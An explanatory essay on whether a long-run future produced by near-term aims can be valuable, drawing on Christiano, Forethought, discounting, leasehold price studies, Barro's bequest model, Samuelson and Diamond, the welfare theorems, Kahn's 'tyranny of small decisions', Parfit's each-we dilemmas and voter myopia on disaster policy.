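# Can a future made by near-term aims be good? How long-run value is created, lost and preserved

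## The question, and what "valuable" could mean

The long-run future is the state of the world over the coming centuries and beyond. A near-term aim is a goal that the person or body pursuing it expects to achieve within years or a few decades, such as earning a wage, bringing in a harvest, selling a profitable product or winning the next election. Most of what people, firms and governments do serves such aims, so they make most of the long-run future as a by-product. Economists, political philosophers and writers on the long-term future have asked whether the results can add up to something good. Their answers differ considerably, partly because they mean different things by "good".

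In *Why might the future be good?*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2013) distinguished two hopeful stories about the future. In the first, the people who make the decisions have lives that matter morally, and they want the best for themselves. By bargaining with one another, they produce a world that is good to live in, and nobody needs to care about the world as a whole. In the second, some people do care about it, and they use whatever influence they have to bring about a rich and valuable future for everyone.

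Both stories could be true of the same world, but people will work on different things depending on which one they rely on. Believers in the first story will want ordinary life to run well, with effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy. They will also want a way to handle externalities, the costs and benefits of a choice that fall on people who have no say in it, for example by taxing factory smoke. Believers in the second story will care more about what future people value and how much money and influence the altruists among them have, so they will see persuading people to care about strangers as a better use of time than fixing the tax code. Christiano remarks that many of his disagreements over particular projects seemed to depend on which story mattered more, and that people seldom discussed that question seriously.

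He himself favours the second story. He suspects that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, though he admits that his reasoning here is mostly hand-waving. But he also expects altruistic values to gain influence without special help, because he thinks patient people come to shape the future. So he puts recruiting altruists second and cares most that the future proceed without disruptions, which is close to what a believer in the first story would want. Deciding what to work on therefore requires both a view about where value comes from and a forecast of what will happen anyway.

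### Two distinctions among aims

Whether a payoff comes soon or late is a separate question from whose benefit a person has in mind. Reading the first story as one about short-sighted people and the second as one about far-sighted people confuses the two. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that Christiano mostly writes of altruists and egoists, although his argument about influence depends on how much people care about the distant future. Crawford thinks the argument is much less plausible in those terms, so he restates it in terms of "longtermists" and "shorttermists".

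Aims can be near-term or long-term, and self-interested or altruistic, and all four combinations are possible. A baker who sells bread to pay this month's rent has a near-term, self-interested aim. A donor who pays for a child's vaccination this year has a near-term, altruistic one. A king who builds a tomb so that people will remember him in a thousand years has something like a long-term, self-interested aim, though the idea sounds odd because lives are short. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future better, adds stranger cases, such as a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or one who wants ever more shrines to his own image. A saver who invests a fortune so that it can help more people several generations later has a long-term, altruistic aim.

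Most people have aims of several kinds at once. Crawford sorts them into rigid camps only to keep his model simple.

Caring about the distant future for unselfish reasons also doesn't guarantee good results. Crawford's examples are religious and political fanatics, including Nazis and Maoists, who had a vision of how the world should be and took their chances to impose it. Forethought uses "aiming at the good" in a narrower sense, to mean trying to bring about whatever is best overall and being ready to change course on learning that something else is better. An altruist who works hard to help the poor but has no interest in whether another cause matters more does good without aiming at the good. If Christiano's second story needs people who aim at the good in this sense, it is more demanding than it first appears.

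The same aims can produce very different futures depending on aggregation, the way many separate choices combine into one outcome through markets, votes, inheritance, competition or imitation. Suppose nine people in ten mildly dislike some practice and the tenth values it more than anything else. A majority vote would ban the practice, but if the ten can bargain, the tenth person may pay the others to put up with it, leaving everyone better off by their own standards. Forethought cites banning goods that only a minority values as one way a society could close off very valuable futures without anyone intending harm.

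When people strike a bargain can also matter. People of moderate wealth may get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, so they can agree fairly easily. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be insatiable, such as a wish for as much territory as possible, and it becomes hard to satisfy them all. So we can't judge a future made by near-term aims from a list of those aims alone.

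### Three standards for a valuable future

Writers who call a future valuable may mean one of three things. The first, which sounds like the weakest standard, is that the future is better than today. The second is that it is good on balance, meaning that the good in it outweighs the bad, so it is better than an empty world. The third and most demanding is that it is near-best, meaning that it achieves most of the value people could feasibly achieve.

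Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define the last of these precisely. They take a best feasible future to be one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%. They define these percentages through gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the near-best future, with near-term extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the other future. Similarly, a future has a tenth of the best feasible value if it is as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that some reasonable moral views don't permit such comparisons.

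They also describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. This future is much better than today and, on almost any view, good on balance, but it may be nowhere near the best. A galaxy's worth of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation that never leaves our solar system. Anyone who thinks that value grows with the number of happy lives must therefore conclude that a small utopia loses nearly all the value that was possible. MacAskill (2025) says in *Introducing Better Futures* that the improvement from the present world to this utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from the utopia to the best feasible futures.

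Someone who cares mainly that people get to live as they wish may disagree, and hold that the common-sense utopia is already about as good as things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill take that view seriously but reject it, arguing that the best futures are a small target. They acknowledge that their own position has an uncomfortable consequence, which few people would find obvious. If the utopia has less than half of the best feasible value, one should give it up for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction.

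A future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of a future with one hundred-thousandth of that value, where the joy and discovery would be real and could far exceed all the good in history so far.

Some of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from using different standards. Christiano, who sounds hopeful, expects a bargain among humanity's long-term interests to produce a future only modestly worse than the one his own values would favor, but by "modestly" he means perhaps a factor of ten. Forethought's essay, which sounds worried, reports that MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it might be. The two estimates are of different quantities, because Christiano assumes that the bargaining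 succeeds and measures against his own values rather than against the best feasible future. Still, the numbers are close, and a loss that Christiano considers modest would leave the future far short of even the "mostly-great" mark.

A future can also meet one of the two lower standards without meeting the other. Suppose, as some people believe, that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world now. A future with half as much of that suffering and no other change would be better than today but could still be bad on balance.

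### Counting later benefits

To apply any of these standards to a long stretch of time, one has to compare benefits that arrive at different dates. Economists do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. If a benefit X arrives after t years and the rate is r, its present value is

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit of $1,000 that arrives in 100 years has a present value of $7.60, because (1 + r)^t is about 131.5. At 1%, the present value is about $370. A difference of four percentage points, which would hardly matter over a year or two, changes the present value almost fiftyfold over a century.

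Under this formula, an aim can also be near-term even if nobody decided to ignore the future. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit loses half its weight for roughly every 14 years it is delayed. A firm that applies this rate to all its projects gives some weight to what happens in a century, but so little that it will almost never change a decision.

It makes sense to discount money because $7.60 invested today at 5% would grow to $1,000 in a century. But this doesn't show that a person's pain in the next century is less bad than the same pain now, so discounting wellbeing needs a separate moral argument. Forethought leaves open that it may be right to discount future value. Moorhouse and MacAskill include a wrong discount rate in their list of errors that could spoil an otherwise good future, since later generations might use up resources quickly that they could have used more slowly and efficiently.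 The choice of rate also affects the standards above. With a high discount rate on wellbeing, nearly all the value at stake lies in the next few decades, and the distant galaxies that made the common-sense utopia look small count for almost nothing.

### The record so far

People have been pursuing near-term aims for a long time, and one can look at what came of it. On human health and income, the past century went remarkably well. Newborns in 1900 had an average life expectancy of 32 years across the world, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and by 2023 the figure was 73. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that deaths of children under five have fallen by more than half since 2000, though 4.9 million still died in 2024. Around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, as the World Bank's *Extreme poverty* estimates. The number was about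 2.3 billion in 1990 and is 811 million in 2026, or one person in ten, by the count in the World Bank's *Poverty*, which draws the line at $3 a day. (The United Nations' *No poverty* has 826 million for the same year.)

Forethought observes that people have mostly sought wealth for themselves and their families, and very rarely for the whole world. It quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner "from their regard to their own interest". The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty since 1990 largely to economic growth in East and South Asia, so this part of the record fits Christiano's first story rather well.

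Health fits it less neatly. Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy* credits longer lives to medicine and public health as well as higher living standards. Vaccination campaigns and clean water depended partly on people who meant to save strangers, usually strangers alive at the time. That is near-term altruism, so the gains in health are better evidence for what near-term aims can do than for what self-interest can. The gains also don't continue automatically. UNICEF and the World Bank both report that progress has slowed over roughly the last ten years.

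Over the same period people built factory farms, which few of them wanted for their own sake. There were none in 1900, and by 2025 they slaughtered over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's figures. Shoppers wanted cheap meat and farmers wanted lower costs. The online essay *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* describes people as "not evil, just lazy", and infers that suffering will fade as technology provides easier ways to meet the same wants. The essay cites no survey to support its claim about motives, and so far the search for cheaper methods has led farming to cause more suffering.

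How one judges the century depends a good deal on how much weight one gives these animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may well outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, in which case the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Someone who gives animals little weight can accept all the figures above and still call the same period the greatest improvement in history.

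## How prices and care for children carry value into the future

People often start work that will bring benefits only after the period they are planning for. A forester plants trees that somebody else will fell, and a family keeps a farm's soil fertile for people it will never meet. Economists can explain much of this without assuming that anyone cares about the distant future. An owner can sell a half-finished project to somebody younger, and parents who care about their children may also benefit later descendants.

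### Selling an unfinished project

Suppose a stand of trees will be worth 100,000 in 60 years, and people can earn 3% a year on other investments. By the present-value formula, the right to fell the trees is worth about 17,000 at planting, 30,700 at year 20 and 55,400 at year 40. If planting costs less than 17,000, someone who plans only 20 years ahead will gain by doing it. She sells the young trees at year 20 for 30,700. The buyer sells them at year 40 for 55,400, and a third owner fells them at year 60. Each owner earns at least the 3% a year available elsewhere, and none plans more than 20 years ahead.

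The same prices discourage owners from felling early. If the trees would fetch 12,000 as fence posts at year 20, an owner who cut them then would herself lose 18,700. She doesn't need to predict what people will build in year 60, because the price combines the guesses of timber merchants and builders. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices in general bring together scattered knowledge in this way.

The third owner pays 55,400 because he expects to fell the timber, the second pays 30,700 because he expects to sell to a third, and the first plants because she expects to sell to a second. The arrangement depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5%, the right to fell is worth only about 5,400 at planting, so a forester whose costs are 10,000 would plant at 3% but not at 5%.

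### What home buyers pay for distant years

Evidence on much longer periods is scarce because people rarely trade anything that pays out only after a century. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended discount rates from 1% to 7% for rules that affect later generations, reasoning that no private market shows the right one.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found such a market in housing. In Singapore and in England and Wales, people can buy a home as a freehold, which lasts for ever, or as a prepaid leasehold, which lasts for a fixed term, commonly between 99 and 999 years. A leaseholder may live in the home, let it or sell the remaining years, but it returns to the freeholder when the term ends. A freehold flat and an identical flat with 100 years left on its lease offer the same benefits for the next 100 years, so any difference in price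 is what buyers will pay today for everything after that.

The researchers examined almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, and about 380,000 private sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. They compared homes sold in the same small area at about the same time, and adjusted for characteristics such as size and age. In England and Wales, flats with 80 to 99 years left on the lease sold for about 16% less than freeholds. The gap was 10% for leases with 100 to 124 years left, 8% for 125 to 149 years and 3% for 150 to 300 years, and there was no gap above 700 years. In Singapore, homes with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8% less than freeholds, while those with 999-year leases sold for the same price as freeholds.

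Leasehold flats do not seem to be worse flats. Tenants would pay less for worse flats but have no reason to care how long the landlord's lease has to run, and Giglio and his co-authors found no systematic difference in rents among about 29,000 London flats listed for rent. Buyers do not seem to dislike leases as such either, since they pay no less for flats with 999-year leases than for freeholds. A harder objection is that freeholders can demand unreasonable sums to extend a lease. British law reduces this worry by giving most leaseholders a right to an extension and letting a tribunal set the price, though the legal costs can run to tens of thousands of pounds.

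To turn these gaps into discount rates, the researchers used a simple formula. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, the share of a freehold's price that comes from rents after year T is

e^(−(r − g)T)

They estimated that housing returns at least 6.5% a year and that rents grow by at most 0.7%. At those rates, rents after year 100 should account for 0.3% of the price, but the actual share was 10% to 15%. A discount rate of about 2.6%, or 1.9% after subtracting rent growth, would fit the data. Since the average return on housing is much higher than that, buyers seem to discount the next few decades at a high rate and more distant ones at a low rate.

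This impressive patience may not come from kindness towards descendants. A buyer who means to move in ten years will still pay extra for a longer lease if she expects the next buyer to do the same, as with the trees. Nobody can tell from the prices alone how much of the premium comes from resale and how much from concern for grandchildren. The patience also has a limit, since at a net rate of 1.9%, all the rents after year 700 add less than one pound to the price of a £500,000 flat.

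*Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025) suggests that the rate is much less stable than a single figure implies. It studies more than 130,000 British flats whose owners had extended their leases, often by 90 years, and compares the change in each flat's price with the change for similar flats nearby whose leases were not extended. This avoids comparing price levels across different buildings, but it assumes that the extended flats would otherwise have risen in price as fast as their neighbours. The net rate fell from about 5.2% in 2000–2006 to 2.7% by 2024.

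For the mid-2000s, which both studies cover, the newer estimate is far above the earlier 1.9%, and the newer study's design gives some reason to prefer it. By the formula above, rents after year 100 made up about half of one percent of a home's price at the start of the period and nearly 7% at the end. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues think the likely cause is a fall in long-term interest rates on safe assets. It is hard to believe that British home buyers came to care twelve times as much about the twenty-second century. The researchers also find that the net rate is higher in places more exposed to floods and subsidence, so buyers seem to pay less for a home because of dangers that may be many decades away.

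### Caring about one's children

Parents pass on a great deal without asking a price for it. In 1974 the economist Robert Barro published a model of how far such care can reach. As Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, set it out, each generation's wellbeing depends on its own consumption and on its children's wellbeing. In the simplest form,

V(t) = u(t) + bV(t+1)

Here V(t) is the overall wellbeing of generation t, u(t) is what it gets from its own consumption, and b is the weight it gives to its children's wellbeing, a number between 0 and 1. But the children's wellbeing depends on the grandchildren's in the same way, so we can replace V(t+1) with u(t+1) + bV(t+2). If we go on doing this, we get

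V(t) = u(t) + bu(t+1) + b²u(t+2) + b³u(t+3) + …

The sum now includes every later generation. A mother who has never thought about the people of the 2300s will act as if she cared about them, because she cares about a child who will care about a child, and so on.

How much she cares depends on b. The tenth generation has a weight of 0.35 if b is 0.9, but less than 0.001 if b is 0.5. With 30 years between generations, halving the weight each generation amounts to a discount rate of about 2.3% a year, not far from the rates in the housing studies.

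The result depends on a small detail, which is that parents care about how well their children's lives go by the children's own standards. Suppose instead that they care only about what their children consume:

V(t) = u(t) + bu(t+1)

The second kind of parent's concern stops at the child. If a farm's well will run dry in the grandchildren's time unless the family uses less water today, a parent of Barro's kind will use less, because the dry well will distress the child. A parent of the second kind has no such reason to save water, and would be happiest if the child spent the whole inheritance on herself.

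Resale can partly solve this problem. If the child can sell the farm, a failing well will lower its price and leave her less to spend, so even a parent who cares only about the child's consumption has a reason to save the water. For things that people can buy and sell, caring about the next generation may be enough. The difference between the two kinds of parent matters most for things without a price, such as a family's good name or a habit of honesty.

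Barro's chain also requires parents to leave something to their children. Some parents expect their children to be much richer than themselves and would rather take money from them than give it. They can't leave their children a private debt, so they leave nothing, and the link to later generations has no effect on how much they save. Aiyagari (1991) constructed an example in which the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, every generation leaves a bequest and the economy behaves like a single person who lives forever. In the other, nobody leaves a bequest and the economy behaves as if parents had no wish to leave one.

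The model's best-known consequence is that public debt leaves neither generation better or worse off. Suppose a government borrows to give every household 1,000 and leaves the next generation to repay it. Parents in Barro's model see that their children will be worse off by the same amount, so they save the 1,000 and add it to their bequests. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence.

Bernheim and Bagwell showed that Barro's model has implications that are plainly false. Children have two sets of grandparents, who are usually unrelated. Suppose both sets give money to the same young couple, and the government takes 100 from one set and gives it to the other. In the model, the first set then gives the couple 100 less, the second gives 100 more, and everyone consumes what they did before. Chains of marriages connect nearly all families in this way, so the model implies that no government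 could redistribute income between any two people, that taxes on work would not discourage anyone from working, and that prices would not affect who gets what. Since none of this resembles the actual world, they concluded that the world is not even approximately as Barro described it. Either many parents and children do not adjust their gifts to each other's circumstances, or people value the act of giving as well as what it achieves.

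Their argument weakens Ricardian equivalence more than it weakens the idea that care reaches beyond one generation. Parents could care a good deal about their children's wellbeing without fully offsetting every tax. But economists can no longer simply assume an unbroken chain of care across generations.

### Saving too little and saving too much

Even a society in which everybody cares about all later generations can leave them too little. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak published this result in 1968, according to the scientific background to Phelps's 2006 Nobel Prize in economics. Suppose you care equally about your child and grandchild, but more about yourself than about either, and your child feels the same way about herself and her descendants. You would then like her to save more for your grandchild than she will choose to.

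Suppose each generation can give up 1 unit of wellbeing to provide the next with 1.5 units. You give every later generation half the weight you give yourself, so you would lose 1 unit for a gain you value at 0.75, and you decline. Every later generation declines for the same reason. Now suppose a law makes every generation do it. You still lose 1, but each later generation gives 1 and receives 1.5, a gain of 0.5, which is worth 0.25 to you. Over five generations of descendants, those gains are worth 1.25 to you, so the law makes you better off by your own standards, and it does the same for every later generation.

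People have used this argument to defend compulsory pension saving. But a single generation would have to pass the law, and its members would be even happier with one that bound only their descendants.

The opposite mistake is also possible, even if nobody is short-sighted. In 1958 Paul Samuelson described an economy in which generations overlap. In its simplest version, people live for two periods, work only in the first, and produce food that rots before the second. Say each young person bakes ten loaves. The young would gladly lend the old five in return for bread later, but the old will die before they can repay, and the people who will have bread by then have not been born. So everyone eats ten loaves when young and none when old, although nobody has broken a contract or charged an unfair price. If each young person gave five loaves to the old, every generation would be better off, including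 the first old one, which would receive bread without having given any.

The scheme works as long as there is always another generation. If people knew which generation would be the last, its young would have no reason to give, the generation before would foresee this, and the arrangement could collapse. A public pension has the same structure, and so does money, which a young person accepts for bread only because she expects somebody younger to accept it from her.

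Peter Diamond added machines and buildings to this picture in 1965. The people in his model invest only to save for their own old age. He showed that they may invest too much, even in perfectly competitive markets. Machines and buildings wear out, and a society with many of them must use much of its output to replace them. Phelps had already worked out the best long-run amount of capital, which economists call the golden rule. At that amount, the return on capital after wear and tear equals the economy's growth rate, and consumption per person is at the highest level that can be sustained.

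Suppose a country with no growth produces the square root of its capital each year, and a tenth of the capital wears out. With 36 units of capital it produces 6, spends 3.6 on replacement and consumes 2.4. With 25 units it produces 5, spends 2.5 on replacement and consumes 2.5. People who start with 36 can therefore consume the extra 11 units now and still consume more every year afterwards. The Nobel Prize committee describes such an economy as leaving resources on the table, since no generation gains from the extra saving.

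A country with 16 units of capital also consumes 2.4. It too could reach 2.5, but only if people first gave up enough consumption to build nine more units, and the benefit would go mostly to others. In this case economics alone does not settle whether they should, because the answer depends on how one weighs one generation against another. The committee notes that the golden-rule savings rate was about the same as the rate in American data, so the United States was not obviously saving far too much or far too little.

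### What efficient markets guarantee

Samuelson's loaves are surprising because of two theorems in economics that people often take to mean that markets produce the best possible result. Both concern a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good when each consumer buys the best bundle she can afford and each firm maximizes its profit.

The first welfare theorem assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, that nobody is big enough to influence prices, and that there are no externalities. It also assumes that some small change in what people consume could always make them a little happier, and that the number of people and goods is finite. Bread next year counts as a different good from bread today. Under these conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change would make someone better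 off without making someone else worse off. The theorem does not apply to Samuelson's economy because it has infinitely many people and goods.

The second welfare theorem is a partial converse of the first. It adds the assumptions that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that firms have no economies of scale, along with some technical conditions. A competitive market can then reach any Pareto-efficient outcome after some redistribution of initial wealth. The transfers must not depend on anything people do, such as how much they work, or people would change their behaviour and the result would no longer hold.

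In January 2026, MacAskill and a commenter named Simon discussed whether this is enough to produce a good future. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) warned against leaving the outcome to markets and geopolitics after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. He saw little reason to think the result would be close to the best possible. Simon replied that markets might be the best route available, provided governments prevented any one superintelligence from dominating the market and taxed activities that harm others. Without market failures, he wrote, the welfare theorems suggest that markets maximise social welfare.

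The philosopher Toby Ord answered that the theorems don't show this. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto efficient, because it may be impossible to help the eight billion without taking something from the one. He granted that this extreme case might not arise in Simon's scenario, where perhaps everyone would end up at least as well off as now. But billions of people are poor now, and a world in which they stay poor could satisfy the first theorem. Under the second theorem, markets can reach the best outcome, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. In Ord's view, the transfer would often contribute more to that outcome than the markets would.

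Simon agreed that he had said too little about redistribution. He restated his view as a hypothesis that markets may be enough when combined with measures against market failure and a system of taxes and transfers, and that existing political institutions may be able to handle the task as economies grow. He added that this might not be so.

Ord is right about the theorems. Simon's revised claim is more reasonable, but the theorems no longer support it, because they don't show whether any government will make the transfers. Both theorems also take people's wants as given and count only those who take part in the market. An economy with factory farms can therefore be Pareto-efficient, because the hens don't take part in the market.

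### Where the mechanisms fail

The forest grows for 60 years because each owner can keep other people out. If nobody owned it, anyone who left a 20-year-old tree standing would be leaving it for someone else to cut. The same is true of fish in the open sea. Weak ownership also greatly weakens the reason to wait. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will seize the trees without compensation, the right to fell them is worth about 5,000 at planting instead of 17,000.

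Even an owner with secure property rights has a financial reason to preserve something only if she can charge for it. Suppose she could replace an old wood full of rare birds with a spruce plantation. If nobody will pay for the birds, the price of the land gives her no reason to keep the wood.

People who are not yet born cannot bid for anything, though today's prices reflect some of what they will want. A tenant in 2130 will pay rent to whoever owns the flat by then, and buyers today pay for the right to that rent, so her wishes already have some effect on the flat's price. But nobody can charge her for a stable climate or the survival of a species, so nobody today can earn money by providing them, however much she would have paid.

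Care for one's descendants is a poor substitute here, even if Barro was right about parents. Someone ten generations from now could have as many as 1,024 ancestors alive today. Each ancestor would bear the full burden of anything they did to help her, and each would be better off if the others helped her instead.

Bids also depend on how much money people have. Suppose a rich man offers two million for a valley he wants as a hunting estate, and the thousand families who live off the land can raise only one million between them. He will get the valley, and the result may be efficient even if the families lose much more well-being than he gains. Inheritance can make such differences in wealth last, since some children begin with a valley and others with nothing. This effect is separate from any tendency of patient investors to grow richer than everybody else.

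Discounting causes trouble even where ownership is secure and everyone has enough money. At 3%, a loss of one trillion in 500 years counts as about 380,000 today, so a firm that applies this rate would refuse to spend 400,000 to prevent it. At 1%, the same loss counts as almost seven billion. Taking the rate from ordinary investments can therefore be a serious error. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, argue that average market returns are misleading for climate policy. They put the right rate below 2.6% for distant benefits from measures that reduce risk to the whole economy. At 2.6%, the trillion would still count as less than three million today.

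Invested money could grow enough to compensate the victims of the loss, but only if somebody set it aside and its managers left it alone for five centuries. If a firm uses the same formula, declines to prevent the loss and pays the 400,000 to its shareholders, the victims get nothing.

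## How small, reasonable choices add up to results nobody wanted

People can each choose sensibly at every step and still bring about results that they themselves dislike. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University.

According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in every season, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little to keep the line open and closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. Each traveller had only chosen how to make individual trips, and nobody had asked them whether the line should exist.

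### Paying for the train on days when one drives

Suppose Ithaca had 10,000 residents, the line lost $100,000 a year, and each resident would have paid $15 a year to know that a train would be there when snow closed the roads. Together they valued that assurance at $150,000 a year, so they would all have been better off paying $10 each to keep the line. But the railway sold only trips, so a resident who took the bus on a clear day paid nothing towards the train, although she was counting on it for the next blizzard.

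The railway would have found it hard to charge for this assurance. It could have sold yearly passes, but the train would also have run for people without them, so each resident would have been better off letting others buy the passes. It could have charged high fares on snowy days, but passengers would have resented them and regulators might have forbidden them. One resident could not have saved the line by taking the train a few more times a year.

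Small decisions can add up to a good result, though Kahn's phrase can suggest that their smallness was the problem. Nobody decides how much bread a city will eat, yet bakers who add up thousands of small purchases get it about right, because a customer pays for nearly everything she gets from a bakery. In Ithaca, the small decisions left out the value people placed on being able to take the train later.

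Closing the line would still have been right if that chance had been worth less than it cost. If each resident had valued it at $8, for example, it would have been worth $80,000 in total, and the line should have closed. We can't tell from the commuters' dismay which case was the real one, because they could regret losing a train that somebody else was paying for even if they wouldn't have paid enough to keep it.

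Residents could have voted on the right question in a referendum and still reached the wrong answer. If 6,000 residents valued the line at $12 each and the rest did not care, a majority would vote for a $10 tax to save something worth only $72,000. If only 4,000 valued it, at $30 each, a majority would close a line worth $120,000. According to a teaching note on Kahn from Living Economics, only governments can offer people big decisions of this kind, but special interests or a lack of foresight often keep them from offering the proper ones. The note also suggests that travellers might have chosen trains if railways had received some of the resources that went to cars, highways and air travel.

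### Marshes and turtles

The ecologist Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes. Nobody planned this; owners converted hundreds of small tracts, and no public body ever considered whether the marshes as a whole should go. Florida's Everglades were damaged in the same way, as drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami were added one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water into the national park, worsened droughts and led to unusually hot fires. Green turtles lost their nesting beaches one by one, while fishermen each decided to catch one more turtle.

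Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, but he cites no survey. His cases also differ from Kahn's, in which the travellers of Ithaca lost something they themselves wanted. A landowner who drains a marsh keeps the profit and leaves most of the damage to fishermen and neighbours. This is an ordinary externality, and a developer who drained the whole marsh at once would have the same incentive.

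Small steps make such damage harder to stop. Suppose a town has 100 plots of marsh, and filling any one of them is worth $10,000. Losing the first plot does $400 of damage to fishing and flood protection, and losing the second does $800, with the damage rising by $400 for each plot because the remaining marsh becomes more valuable. The town should stop after 25 plots. An official who recalculates the damage for each application will stop there, but one who keeps using the first plot's figure will approve all 100, and the last will do $40,000 of damage.

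Odum wanted higher authorities to set limits for whole regions, and scientists and planners to learn to think about whole systems. He was not optimistic, because agencies with the power to set limits often got caught up in their own procedures and left the decisions to lower levels by default, and because politicians found it easier to rule on a single tract of land than to plan for a coast.

### Each-we dilemmas

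In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder version of the problem, which he called an each-we dilemma. If each person does what is better by his own aims, all of them do worse by those same aims. This can happen even when nobody is ignorant or careless. Asking everyone the big question may not solve it, because a person who agrees to the common plan still does better by breaking it.

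Suppose ten families fish a lake, and each can set two nets or three. Once the fish population has settled, the yearly catch per net is 40 tonnes minus one tonne for every net in the lake. If every family sets two nets, the 20 nets catch 20 tonnes each, so each family gets 40 tonnes. If one family adds a third net, the catch per net falls to 19 tonnes, so that family gets 57 tonnes and each of the others gets 38.

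The other families then have the same reason to add a net. When all ten have done so, there are 30 nets catching 10 tonnes each, and each family gets 30 tonnes instead of 40. Yet a family that went back to two nets on its own would get only 22. Each family does better with three nets than with two, whatever the others do. A single owner of the lake would set 20 nets and catch 400 tonnes, 100 more than the families catch with 30.

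Looking further ahead would not help the families. The lake can supply these catches every year, so a family that wants to provide for its great-grandchildren has the same reason to set a third net as one that wants to eat well now. The families need not be selfish either, since they may be fishing only to feed their children.

Parfit thought that parents were especially prone to such dilemmas. Suppose two teachers are each good at the subject the other's child is failing. Each can tutor her own child, raising its mark by 5 points, or the other's child, raising that child's mark by 10. Whatever the other teacher does, her own child gains 5 more points if she tutors it herself. But if both do this, each child gains only 5 points, when each would have gained 10 if they had swapped. Two friends could easily agree to swap, but a thousand strangers who each want their own child to have the best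 start would find it much harder.

Altruists can fall into the same trap if they care about different things. If one family gives its whole catch to a school and another gives its catch to a clinic, each does best for its own cause by using a third net, but both causes end up with less. Parfit pointed out that people who all want exactly the same thing avoid this particular trap. Someone who cares equally about all ten families would not use the first extra net, because its owner would gain 17 tonnes while the other nine families would lose 18 in total.

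But even she might choose wrongly in a larger group. On a lake a hundred times bigger, with 1,000 families, each of the other families would lose about 20 kilograms out of 40 tonnes if she added a net. She might think such a small loss could not matter, but the 999 losses together would still slightly exceed her gain. Parfit considered it a mistake to ignore effects just because each is tiny or imperceptible.

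Parfit also drew different conclusions about self-interest and morality. Advice on pursuing one's own interests is meant for one person at a time, so it can be good advice even if everyone would be worse off if they all took it. A moral code is meant for everybody, so Parfit thought ordinary morality had a serious fault: parents who all follow it can leave all their children worse off. He proposed revising it for such cases, so that people do what would be better for everyone's children, provided enough others will do the same. Many fishing communities have reached a similar result by agreeing on limits and punishing those who break them.

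### What American voters reward

Governments should be able to escape these traps by making everyone contribute to a levee or a railway, but politicians also respond to what voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for helping after disasters but not for preparing for them.

They combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they added up spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself at other elections, allowing for national swings, the amount of damage and the party's previous vote in the county. This comparison removes lasting differences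 between counties, such as being on a hurricane coast, but it can't rule out the effects of every local change that coincided with the spending.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of a county's vote. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was close to zero. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

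Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle. After discounting at 4% and allowing for levees and equipment to wear out, they put the total benefit at about $15. By the usual statistical standard, the four-year figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

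The researchers found little sign that voters forget quickly or cannot wait, though the word "myopic" in the title suggests one or the other. Relief in the year before an election won about as much support as relief over three years. Voters also did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit does not seem to be the explanation. Larger projects did not win more votes either.

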